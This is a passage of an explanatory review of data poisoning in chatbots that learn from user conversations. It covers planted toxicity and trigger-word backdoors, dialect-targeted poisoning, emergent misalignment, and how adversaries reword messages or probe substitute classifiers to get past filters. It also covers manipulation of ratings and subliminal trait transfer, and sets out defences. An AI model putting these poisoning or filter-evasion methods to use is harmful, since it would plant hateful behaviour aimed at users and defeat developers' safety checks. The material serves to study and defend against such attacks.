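|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
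| 1% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 20.7% | 0.6% | 17.2% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 37.8% | 3.4% | 24.4% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 52.9% | 12.2% | 34.2% | 5.6% |
| 30% | 60.5% | 22.0% | 40.1% | 7.6% |
| 40% | 66.5% | 35.4% | 42.9% | 8.7% |

At 1%, the abusive tweets caused more toxicity than the toxic chatbot did. With the tweets, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 13.8% of toxic prompts, but still to almost no clean ones.

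The chatbots learned to answer abuse with abuse long before they became abusive to polite users. The training data encourage this, because when a toxic user keeps talking, the context contains earlier insults and the response contains another. The test probably exaggerates the effect, since the toxic prompts came from Reddit threads in which somebody had given a toxic reply. Even so, a developer who tested the 1% chatbot with friendly questions would find almost nothing wrong. The problem would affect users who swear at the chatbot and perhaps those who paste in abuse they have received.

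These curves show how good a filter needs to be. On toxic prompts, the rate rises steeply and then flattens, so removing half of the toxic conversations from a batch that is 40% toxic would lower DD-BART's rate only from 66.5% to 52.9%. To get the rate below 10%, the developer would have to remove almost all of them. On clean prompts, a mediocre filter would help much more, since cutting the toxic share from 40% to 10% lowers the rate from 35.4% to 3.4%.

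A batch in which 30% of conversations contain toxicity is plausible. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a later release of the WildChat logs, from which the publishers removed 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the total, and kept 3.20 million. Some of the removals must have been false alarms, and most of the text flagged in the earlier release was sexual rather than hateful, so for hate alone, the bottom rows of the table are probably less relevant than the top ones.

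### What the filters achieved

Weeks and colleagues tested several defences with toxic users in 30% of conversations. One filtered the training data with their own classifier, and another filtered it with Perspective API. A third used their own classifier to filter both the training data and the chatbot's replies. A fourth used the classifier to label each training reply as toxic or clean, without deleting any, so that the developer could later ask the chatbot for clean replies.

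They ran each test twice. In the second run, an adaptive adversary reworded the toxic messages to make them harder for classifiers to recognise while keeping their meaning. This adversary could neither see nor query the developer's filter. The table shows the response toxicity rates on toxic prompts:

| Defence | DD-BART, original wording | DD-BART, reworded | BlenderBot, original wording | BlenderBot, reworded |
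|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 56.8% | 40.1% | 33.8% |
| Own training filter | 5.9% | 36.7% | 2.2% | 15.8% |
| Perspective as training filter | 10.9% | 31.0% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Own filter on training data and replies | 5.4% | 18.2% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Labels instead of deletion | 6.6% | 33.5% | 2.1% | 16.4% |

With the original wording, the researchers' own filter removed nine-tenths of DD-BART's toxicity on toxic prompts and all the measured toxicity on clean ones. The remaining toxicity rate on toxic prompts, 5.9%, was about nine times that of a chatbot trained on conversations with no toxic users.

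That result overstates how well the filter works, because the classifier that filtered the training data was also used to create the attack and to judge the retrained chatbot's replies. The toxic chatbot had learned only from Reddit comments that the classifier scored above 99%, and the classifier then picked the most toxic of several possible messages. The classifier caught 96.7% of the toxic messages sent to DD-BART, compared with 65.9% of the toxic comments in its ordinary test. The experiment was therefore unlikely to include hate that the classifier couldn't recognise, and if the retrained chatbot had produced any, the classifier wouldn't have counted it.

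Weeks and colleagues did not use Perspective to write the messages, so its 10.9% is a better guide to an off-the-shelf filter, although they still used their own classifier to judge the replies. They also had to lower Perspective's threshold to 0.5, because at 0.9, which they give as the recommended value, it detected only 17.3% of the toxic messages. A filter with 17.3% recall would leave about as many toxic messages as an unfiltered attack on 25% of conversations. Judging by the unfiltered results, DD-BART would then have given toxic replies to between 53% and 61% of toxic prompts, so the filter would have had very little effect.

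The tests with reworded messages are more convincing, because the researchers retrained the judging classifier, but not the filter, to recognise the rewording. Their own filter removed only about a third of DD-BART's toxicity, and Perspective removed a little under half. On clean prompts, the rate of toxic replies was 8.0% with their own filter and 18.7% with no filter. Rewording seems to have weakened the attack only slightly, since the unfiltered rate on toxic prompts fell from 60.5% to 56.8%, though the two figures come from different classifiers.

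Checking the chatbot's replies as well as its training data halved the remaining toxicity, to 18.2%. This wasn't certain to help, because a chatbot that has learned from disguised insults might produce equally disguised ones. Some evidently got past the second check.

A filter can also miss undisguised toxic messages. Weeks and colleagues trained another filter only on comments that annotators had labelled as insults. Its recall was 70.1% on the messages sent to DD-BART and 59.8% on those sent to BlenderBot, compared with about 96% for the full classifier. They did not report response toxicity rates for this filter, but the unfiltered results allow a rough estimate. A filter that misses 30% of the messages in an attack on 30% of conversations leaves about as many as an unfiltered attack on 9%. In an unfiltered attack on 10% of conversations, DD-BART gave toxic responses to 37.8% of toxic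 prompts. This estimate may be too high, because the same method gives about 10% for the full classifier, where the measured rate was 5.9%. Still, it suggests that a filter with 70% recall could leave about half of the chatbot's learned toxicity in place.

A larger model wasn't easier to protect. In *Optimus*, which shares several researchers with this study, filtering alone only lowered the rate for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot from 50.8% to between 28% and 38%.

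### Toxicity that waits for a trigger

Weeks and colleagues also tested an adversary who wants the chatbot to be toxic only when a particular word appears. The planted toxic messages follow harmless ones containing that word, so the chatbot can learn to connect the two. This attack is harder to notice because the chatbot usually behaves normally when the word is absent. If the word names a religion or an ethnic group, the attack could single out the people most likely to use it.

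This attack needed more toxic conversations to work. When 1% of the conversations were toxic, DD-BART gave toxic replies to just 0.1% of harmless prompts containing the trigger word. The rate rose to 48.8% at 5% and 89.6% at 30%, where only 3.3% of prompts without the word got a toxic reply. BlenderBot's rate never exceeded about 8% until the adversary switched to a more repetitive toxic chatbot, when it reached 99.5%. Because of that repetition, the developer can also catch the attack by searching the batch for near-duplicates.

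Either training filter reduced the trigger attack to under 1% when the toxic messages kept their original wording. This fits the unfiltered results, in which the chatbot didn't learn the trigger from a 1% attack, because a filter with 97% recall turns a 30% attack into roughly a 1% attack. For general toxicity, even 1% was enough in these experiments to change how the chatbots answered toxic prompts.

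The attack with reworded messages survived filtering far better on DD-BART than on BlenderBot. DD-BART's rate with the trigger word was 61.6% without a filter, 46.6% with the researchers' filter and 38.7% with Perspective. BlenderBot's fell from 96.9% to under 3% with either filter. Weeks and colleagues found that, for BlenderBot, only 16.5% of the reworded messages that got past the adversary's own test classifier also got past the researchers' filter. They expected better rewording to make the attack stronger.

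### How far the results carry over to real chatbots

The simulated users are the largest source of uncertainty, as Weeks and colleagues acknowledge. Chatbots talking to chatbots produce very regular conversations. After retraining, BlenderBot's perplexity on such conversations was only 1.8, so it could predict them very easily. Real users are much less predictable, and nobody knows whether that would make planted toxicity easier or harder to learn. The simulated harmless users also don't tease, swear in a friendly way or quote insults, so the experiments can't measure the harm from the filter's false positives.

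Both chatbots are far smaller than current assistants. They also learned to imitate users' messages, whereas developers mostly train assistants on the assistants' own replies. The results apply most directly to companion and social chatbots that learn to talk like their users.

The experiments cover only one round of retraining. A real chatbot would then have new conversations, and if it had become ruder, its users might become ruder too, which would make the next batch of training conversations worse. The experiments also leave out anything the developer might do about accounts, such as limiting how many messages one person can contribute.

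Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot's rates were lower because its training on empathetic dialogue protected it, but the two chatbots differed in other ways. Based on the published settings, DD-BART received about 45,000 updates during retraining, while BlenderBot received about 2,800 at a higher learning rate. A different chatbot played the users for each. Testing the explanation would require retraining two copies of one model, only one of which had already been trained on the empathetic dialogues.

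### Toxicity aimed at one dialect

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, tested whether a chatbot can learn to be toxic towards speakers of one dialect. They used GPT-4o to write prompts in African American English (AAE), each with a toxic reply based on one of ten stereotypes about Black people. They mixed up to 200 of these pairs into 4,000 or 15,000 ordinary instructions and replies, and trained two Llama models on the result. Then they gave the models prompts in AAE and the same prompts in standard English, and scored the replies with Detoxify:

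| Toxic pairs | Share of training data | 1B model, AAE | 1B model, standard | 3B model, AAE | 3B model, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 1% | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.33% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.66% | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 1.31% | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 5% | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |

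Toxicity rose mainly for AAE, but the scores vary too erratically to show how toxicity depends on the amount of toxic data. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.6 after 50 toxic pairs and 1.5 after 100. With 200 toxic pairs among 15,000 ordinary ones, the smaller model scored 66.1 and the larger one 2.4, although Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. Repeated training runs would show how much of this variation is due to chance.

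The results differed between dialects because every toxic reply in the training data followed a prompt in AAE, so the dialect served as a trigger, much like the trigger words that Weeks and colleagues used. The experiment shows that a model can learn to connect toxicity with a way of writing, even when there is no single word that a developer could search for. It doesn't show that AAE speakers would get the worst replies if the toxic messages were spread evenly across dialects.

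A training filter could accidentally help create such a connection. If a filter removes many friendly exchanges in AAE and keeps the politely racist ones, as the audits suggest it might, filtering would raise the share of AAE exchanges that are racist. No experiment has tested whether this happens with real conversations.

Abbas and colleagues also used GPT-4o to look for stereotypes in the replies, and it found them in up to 72% of the larger model's replies to AAE prompts. It also found stereotypes in replies from models with very low Detoxify scores, so a developer who used Detoxify to check a retrained chatbot could pass one that had learned to treat Black users as lazy or criminal. The researchers also report that the retrained models answered some hostile prompts with racial slurs, although the toxic training pairs contained none. Presumably the slurs were in the models' original training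 data, and the toxic pairs weakened whatever had kept the models from using them. A chatbot may therefore produce kinds of toxicity that were absent from the toxic text the filter missed.

### Does the number of toxic messages matter, or their share?

Weeks and colleagues always trained on 60,000 messages, so the number of toxic messages and their share rose together, and the experiments cannot show which one matters. If it is the share, a filter that leaves 0.42% of the data toxic is equally safe for a batch of any size. If it is the number, the same filter becomes less safe as the chatbot gains users, because each batch contains more toxic conversations.

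The largest experiments on this question suggest that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training text, at least for triggers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, planting documents that taught them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

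Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that includes retraining on conversations. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They needed about the same number of planted examples whether the harmless data contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples. Experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results.

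The figure of 250 doesn't apply in every case. When Weeks and colleagues planted a trigger in 1% of conversations, each training set contained roughly 240 toxic messages connected with the trigger, and DD-BART learned almost nothing from them. The number needed probably depends on the model, the training settings and how hard the behaviour is to learn. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their triggers. They didn't test whether triggers planted in early training survive the safety training that follows.

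Ordinary conversations almost never contain the trigger phrase, so they give the model almost no examples of how to respond to it politely. Polite answers to rude users, however, do train the model against ordinary toxicity. The share of toxic conversations in the training data therefore probably matters more for ordinary toxicity than for a trigger.

Some evidence for this comes from emergent misalignment. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad data, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the degree of misalignment depended on the share of incorrect data in the training mix. In a model trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment. If toxicity behaved the same way, the next clean batch might repair much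 of the harm from a bad one.

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, of which 10% to 90% were correct. In finance, health and law, they saw noticeable moral misalignment only when more than three-quarters of the examples were wrong. In coding, they saw no effect, whatever the share of wrong examples. The paper deserves little weight, however, because they contradict these results in their discussion, where they claim that dangerous answers increased tenfold with only 10% to 25% incorrect data.

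Learning to give wrong advice is different from learning to insult people, and Weeks and colleagues found a clear effect at 1%. Nobody has yet varied the number and the share of ordinary toxic messages separately in a large current model, so a developer can't assume that a low percentage is safe in a very large batch.

### Which messages the filter leaves behind

Two filters that remove the same number of toxic messages can produce quite different chatbots. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), researchers removed 20% of the bad examples from a training set that causes emergent misalignment. Depending on which examples they removed, the model's misalignment rate fell by 5 percentage points or rose by 10. A filter that removes only the toxic messages with obvious slurs might therefore help less than you would expect from its recall, and could conceivably do harm.

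The messages that do most to make a chatbot give harmful answers may not look harmful. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which training on 100 harmless examples raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from a model to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. He and colleagues selected the harmless examples by their gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model, and chose those that pushed it in the same direction as harmful examples. Many were lists or mathematics questions, which a toxicity classifier would not flag.

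Reddy and colleagues used this to filter about 940,000 training examples, removing the 20% whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were harder to trick into giving harmful answers, by up to 22% on one standard automated attack. The method also did better than a language model that judged each example's content. They tested resistance to trickery, not how often the models gave toxic replies to ordinary users, so the method might help less with hateful replies.

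Removing the riskiest examples doesn't always restore a model's safety. *DataShield* (2026) applied a similar 20% cut to Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions. After training on the rest, a Llama 3 model still complied with 60% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 12.75% before this training. The effect depends on the model as well as the data. Training on Alpaca, another public set, barely affected Llama 3's safety but severely damaged the safety of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In *No Safe Dose*, even fine-tuning image generators on only safe pictures made them produce more unsafe ones.

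A chatbot can also give unsafe replies that no filter on new conversations could prevent. *DATE-LM* (2025) compared models trained on harmless data with and without a small proportion of unsafe examples. On prompts from ToxicChat, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave unsafe replies 40.7% of the time when trained with the unsafe examples and 32.0% without them. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 17.3% and 11.3%. A filter that removed every unsafe example would therefore have left most of the unsafe replies.

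### Stricter filters and better tests

If a few missed messages can do harm, the developer might accept many more false positives to miss fewer. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested this trade-off with models of up to 521 million parameters, using a classifier to keep them from learning unwanted content. A very aggressive threshold could remove nearly all of the unwanted content, along with most of the rest. Larger models made better use of what was left. A company with more conversations than it can use might accept that loss. But much of the harmless text removed by a strict toxicity filter would be messages that classifiers already tend to misjudge, such as banter in AAE.

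Whatever the threshold, the developer has to test the retrained chatbot, and the choice of prompts largely determines what the test can find. General ability tests are unlikely to reveal a problem. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained small language models from scratch on data that was up to 25% toxic. Their scores on a broad multiple-choice exam stayed between about 31% and 33%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the exam couldn't have revealed much damage, but results on other tasks also barely changed.

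Tests of toxicity can miss problems too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that a model trained on a mix of harmless and bad data can behave well in ordinary tests but badly in contexts that resemble the bad data. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversation, average misalignment in those contexts rose with the share of insecure code, though on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share. Similarly, a chatbot retrained on imperfectly filtered conversations could pass a test of polite questions and still be hateful to someone who writes like the toxic users did.

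## Adversaries who study the filter

In Weeks and colleagues' experiments, the adversary reworded toxic messages without seeing or querying the developer's filter. A real adaptive adversary might know more about the filter, but anyone trying to get hateful messages into a training set faces an unusual difficulty, because the developer never tells users which conversations the filter removed.

Early spammers also had no reliable way to tell which tactics were working, according to an article on 150sec. A spammer can find out by opening an account with the email provider, sending it spam and checking the inbox, but an outsider has no comparable way to check a training set.

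### What an outsider can observe

An adversary's quickest clue to the filter is how the chatbot reacts. Users could learn something about BlenderBot 3's live moderation from its abrupt changes of subject, but such reactions reveal less about the training filter. If a developer uses the same classifier for both jobs, with a lower threshold for training data, the training filter will remove everything the live system flagged and some of what it let through. A refusal would then mean that the message won't enter the training set, but a message that got a normal answer might still be removed. The refusal may also come from the chatbot's own safety training, in which case it isn't evidence about any classifier.

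Outsiders can learn more per query from public moderation tools. OpenAI's endpoint returns scores as well as a flag, so they can see whether new wording has brought a message closer to passing even if the flag stays the same. They still have to guess whether the developer filters with that tool, and at what threshold.

If the filter uses a published model, an outsider can test any number of messages on it without the developer noticing. But a guard model's classifications also depend on its written policy, which the developer can keep private.

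An outsider can observe the training filter's decisions only through their effect on the next release of the chatbot, and that effect is hard to detect. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in toxic replies from 1% to 2%, the outsider would have to send about 2,300 test prompts to each version. Even then, other users' messages or a change in the training method might have caused the rise. If the rate stayed the same, the filter might have caught the planted messages, or there might have been too few for the chatbot to learn from.

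Adversaries therefore do almost all their probing on a substitute for the real filter. How useful this is depends on whether the two make the same mistakes, and in Weeks and colleagues' BlenderBot test they often didn't.

### Filtering as a game

Much of the theory comes from research on spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who pays a cost for each change to a message. Their classifier was naive Bayes, which gives each word a weight based on how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, and flags a message if the total exceeds a threshold. The adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that satisfies

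total reduction in score ≥ current score − threshold

and sends the message unchanged if even the cheapest set costs more than getting through is worth.

The classifier can respond by working out which original messages the adversary would have turned into the one it received. If *A*(*x*) is the adversary's altered version of message *x*, the probability of receiving a spam message *x*′ becomes

*P*(*x*′ | spam, after changes) = Σ *P*(*x* | spam), summed over every *x* for which *A*(*x*) = *x*′

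A message that barely passes the filter because it contains a few very innocent words now looks suspicious, since a spammer would have written one like it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam emails. When the adversary could add up to 20 words to each spam email, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the filter that anticipated the changes missed 93. When the adversary instead replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the filter that anticipated the changes missed 164.

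These results depend on the strong assumptions that each side knows the other's costs, the adversary knows the filter's exact weights, and the filter's developer knows the adversary's exact strategy. An outsider who never sees a training filter's decisions can't calculate how far a message is from the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that nobody had tampered with the data used to train the original filter. A developer who retrains a filter on users' conversations can't assume that, because the adversary may have written some of them.

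They also simulated repeated rounds, in which the adversary trained a copy of the filter on the filter's latest decisions and used the copy to plan the next changes. The two sides never stabilized. Words that the adversary added in one round looked suspicious after retraining, so the adversary stopped using them. After the next retraining they no longer looked suspicious, and the adversary used them again.

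### Learning a filter by querying it

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the adversary knows the filter. Their adversary starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit any other message to see whether it passes. The adversary tries to find a passing message that differs as little as possible from the one it wants to send.

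Researchers have proved that an adversary can feasibly evade linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature as naive Bayes does, by querying them. If the features are words that are either present or absent, and every change counts equally, the adversary can find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. Working out whether a particular word affects the filter can be computationally intractable, but the adversary can evade the filter without knowing this, so evasion takes much less knowledge than copying the filter.

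Lowd and Meek tested the method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and how many words the adversary considered. More than half the time, the resulting message needed at most 17% more changes than the best possible one. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the method failed at the first step because it couldn't find any word that mattered. Lowd and Meek expected that real adversaries could get around this, and that knowing the subject would greatly reduce the number of queries.

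With this method, the adversary needs the answer to each query before choosing the next. If the only answers came from monthly releases of a chatbot, 9,000 queries would take 750 years. An adversary could test several wordings in the same month, but would need to send enough copies of each to change the chatbot noticeably. If that took 250 messages per wording, as in Souly and colleagues' trigger experiments, 9,000 wordings would require more than two million messages.

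The filter might also change in the meantime. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an adversary learns about a filter stays useful after retraining, and how much someone can learn by observation alone. These are the main uncertainties for a training filter. Their proofs don't cover guard models, which are not linear. The theory suggests that probing a hidden training filter directly is impractical, but that probing a public substitute can take little effort.

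### When everyone knows the rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies what a decision-maker can do when the classifier is public. It gives the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because children from homes with many books tend to do well. Parents who know the rule can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

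In the model, a person gains 1 if the classifier accepts them and loses 1 if it rejects them. Changing their features from *x* to *y* costs *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected person makes the change only if it costs less than 2. The decision-maker knows the costs and chooses a classifier *f* to maximise

Pr[*h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*))]

where *h*(*x*) is the correct decision about the original person and Δ(*x*) is what that person changes into. In a simple version of the school example, if suitable families own at least 100 books and any family would buy up to 50 more to get a place, the school should require 150.

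Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to get arbitrarily close to the best possible classifier when costs are separable, meaning that they depend on the difference between a value assigned to the new state and one assigned to the old, as with the price of books. For general costs, even approximating the best classifier closely is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that local optima, classifiers that no small adjustment would improve, are also hard to find. These are worst-case results, so a developer may still find a good filter in practice. When Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had estimated the costs imperfectly.

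The main drawback of disguising hate is that the message loses meaning. A writer who makes an insult vague enough to pass the filter may leave little for the chatbot to learn. The cost function for these disguises probably isn't separable, because a substitution that preserves one message's meaning can ruin another's.

In the model, everyone also wants to be accepted. In the school example, suitable families with 100 books buy another 50 and still get in. But harmless chatbot users have no reason to reword their messages to get them into a training set. If a developer lowers the toxicity threshold to account for disguised toxic messages, the filter removes harmless messages that already score too high, such as banter in African American English.

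The order of moves may also differ from that in Hardt and colleagues' game, where the decision-maker commits to a classifier first and people respond. A developer who filters stored conversations can choose the filter after the adversary has written the messages. If moderators discover a new euphemism in March, the developer can screen February's chats for it.

### What secrecy is worth

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, went further and showed that hiding a classifier can make it less accurate. In their model, loan applicants estimate a bank's hidden classifier *f* from the results of people they know. If their estimate is *f̂*, the price of opacity is

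error(*f*, when people respond to *f̂*) − error(*f*, when people respond to *f*)

A positive price means that the bank would make fewer mistakes if it published the classifier. The price can be large even if the estimate is good, because applicants make the smallest change they think will be enough. Many end up close to the boundary, where a small error in the estimate leaves them on the wrong side. Ghalme and colleagues showed that the bank rejects everyone whose result changes for this reason, but would have accepted them if it had published the classifier. Some of these people would have repaid their loans.

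For a training filter, the same reasoning favours secrecy. The people who adjust their messages to get past it are mainly those trying to plant toxic text, so the filter should reject those who misjudge the boundary. Secrecy doesn't make harmless users' messages less likely to pass, since they weren't trying to adapt, but it does deny them the chance to find out that the filter misclassifies their dialect. A developer could get much of the benefit of both secrecy and openness by publishing error rates for different groups while keeping the classifier and threshold private. However, *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) proves that choosing the best partial information to release about a classifier is NP-hard in general.

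### People against a retrained classifier

Chatbot developers have tested repeated attack and repair with real people. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then asked crowdworkers to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Each success earned a point, up to a maximum of five. Workers had two attempts at each point and saw the classifier's result after every attempt.

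After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers added them to the training data, retrained the classifier and started another round. From then on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. About 74% of the messages submitted in the first round got through, compared with 18% in the third.

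The workers adapted by changing how they expressed hostility. In a sample of 100 first-round messages that got past the classifier, none contained profanity, 19 used figurative language and 23 used negation. In 100 offensive messages from people who had no classifier to beat, 13 contained profanity, 11 used figurative language and 12 used negation. The messages written to beat the classifier were also more often aimed at a protected group (25% compared with 16%). Once people have learned to evade a filter, hate may therefore make up a larger share of the toxic messages it misses.

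Dinan and colleagues also trained a comparison classifier on 3,000 offensive messages that workers had written without trying to beat anything. The table shows each classifier's recall on the messages from each round, and its recall and precision on ordinary Wikipedia comments:

| Added to the Wikipedia training data | Round 1 recall | Round 2 recall | Round 3 recall | Wikipedia recall | Wikipedia precision |
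|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81.5% | 85.3% |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 58% | 20% | 8% | 82.0% | 82.2% |
| Round 1 messages | 70% | 0% | 22% | 84.3% | 78.6% |
| Messages from rounds 1 and 2 | 81% | 57% | 0% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| Messages from all three rounds | 86% | 59% | 50% | 86.1% | 71.4% |

The zeros are by design, because workers got credit only for messages that the relevant classifiers had missed. Each round's test contained 100 offensive messages, so the recall figures could easily be off by several percentage points.

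Examples of evasion were far more useful than ordinary examples of abuse, which helped very little against the later rounds. With them, the final classifier missed 14% of toxic Wikipedia comments instead of 18%, but it produced about two and a half times as many false positives. Dinan and colleagues didn't check who had written the harmless comments it flagged.

The final classifier was still vulnerable to messages that depended on context. When workers had to continue a conversation instead of writing a single message, their average score rose to 2.89. In one exchange, someone says they love to read, and the reply is that reading the menu doesn't count. The rise may have been larger than the score suggests, because the paper also reports that 77% of the messages in this round got past both classifiers. With two attempts per point, that should have produced an average of about 4.7. After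 training on these conversations, a classifier that could see the earlier turns had an F1 score of 0.66, compared with 0.59 for one that couldn't.

The workers saw a verdict within moments, an advantage that attackers of a training filter lack. The researchers also had an advantage, because every worker told them which messages were offensive. In real deployment data, nobody labels the successful evasions, so the developer has to find them.

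Current guard models are larger than this classifier and were trained on many more examples of attacks. Some do very well on collections of known tricks, but such results can be misleading. In Dinan and colleagues' second round, a classifier that caught 70% of the first round's messages was still vulnerable to new ones.

### Which defences help

Secrecy works best when the developer doesn't use the same classifier in public. If the live chatbot uses a different classifier from the training filter, adversaries who practice against the chatbot are testing their messages on a substitute. The two classifiers should also be trained on different data, because models that learned from the same comments tend to miss the same things.

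Using several classifiers on the training data makes evasion harder but increases false positives. Suppose a disguised message has a 40% chance of passing each of three filters. If their errors were independent, only 6.4% of these messages would pass all three. But if each filter wrongly flags 3% of harmless messages, together they could remove almost 9%. In practice errors overlap, so the developer would lose fewer harmless messages but also catch fewer disguised ones.

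Rate limits slow down anyone probing a live system. At 100 messages a day, sending 9,000 queries takes three months with one account, or nine days with ten. Rate limits don't stop an attacker from practicing on a downloaded model. Limiting how much each account can contribute to the training set is more useful because it restricts the attack itself, but the developer must keep a pseudonym that links each person's messages. A developer could also go further and give users trust scores.

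Waiting before screening a batch of conversations slows the adversary's feedback and gives the developer time to learn about new disguises. That time helps the screening only if the developer updates the filter with what they learn.

Retraining on discovered evasions helps against similar messages. The developer should keep the old examples when adding new ones. Dinan and colleagues did so, and their classifiers still detected the first round's messages. In Dalvi and colleagues' simulation, each round's copy of the filter was trained only on the latest messages, so the same words kept becoming useful again.

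Human checks of a random sample are the hardest defence for adversaries to practise against, because no public model reproduces the reviewers' judgement. But they are poor at finding small attacks. If a million messages include 250 planted ones, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has a 22% chance of seeing at least one, and may not recognise it as planted. Searching for near-duplicates or for accounts that repeat themselves is likely to work better against an attack of that size.

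### Harm without toxic text

All of these defences look for toxic messages, but a user can also influence a chatbot through ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much damage a single user could do with only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The user sometimes got the model to produce false statements, and gave those a thumbs-up. The statements were about subjects such as an imaginary animal or a fall in share prices, so a toxicity classifier would have had nothing to flag.

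Hillel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated replies, of which 200 were manipulated. Before training, the model chose the false claim about an imaginary creature in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the user worded the prompts. Random guessing would give 50%, so these results may reflect guessing rather than a learned preference for the claim. Fake financial news had a stronger effect, raising the rate from 34% to 81%. The rate was still 73% with only 100 manipulated ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, and the researchers concluded that the number of manipulated ratings matters more than their share.

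The model rarely repeated the false claims when the researchers asked open questions, which is how people normally use a chatbot. With half of 10,000 ratings manipulated, it did so in 16% of its answers. Insecure programming habits transferred much more easily and appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions. The effect also depended on the training method. With a common alternative, the reported figures were only 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones.

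This attack applies directly to user conversations because it needs only what an ordinary user has. Nobody has shown that it can make a chatbot hateful. It seems most plausible for polite falsehoods about a group, such as an invented crime statistic, which a toxicity classifier would probably pass. The experiments also used small open models and left out whatever checks companies apply to ratings. A developer could look for users who keep rewarding the same unusual claim, or ignore ratings on replies whose wording the user dictated.

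Harmless text could also pass on a trait that it never mentions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which a language model instructed to love cats wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed everything except the numbers and trained a second model on them. The second model then sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. No content filter could have caught this, because the text contained no words.

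Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. In the open models they tested, it appeared only with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original model unchanged. It disappeared when they trained the whole model, and they never saw it in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the system prompt. One model named wolves 9% of the time before training. After training, it named them up to 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only about 13% of the time with no system prompt. LoRA may not be the whole explanation, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains those for customers.

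People's own messages are unlikely to pass on traits this way, since another model wrote all the training text in these experiments. The risk is more relevant to an assistant that learns from its own well-rated replies. If one version had picked up a prejudice, its harmless replies might help pass it to the next version, particularly if the developer used LoRA and kept the same system prompt. This is speculative, because Nief and colleagues tested preferences for things like animals, trees and bands, and trained on numbers rather than conversations.

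## Experiments with alternatives to deleting flagged messages

A filter that scores each message separately ignores everything else the same person has written. Deleting flagged exchanges also keeps the chatbot from learning how to answer hostile messages well. Researchers have therefore tried judging users by all their messages, replacing toxic replies with better ones, and keeping toxic text in the training data with a label or a lower weight.

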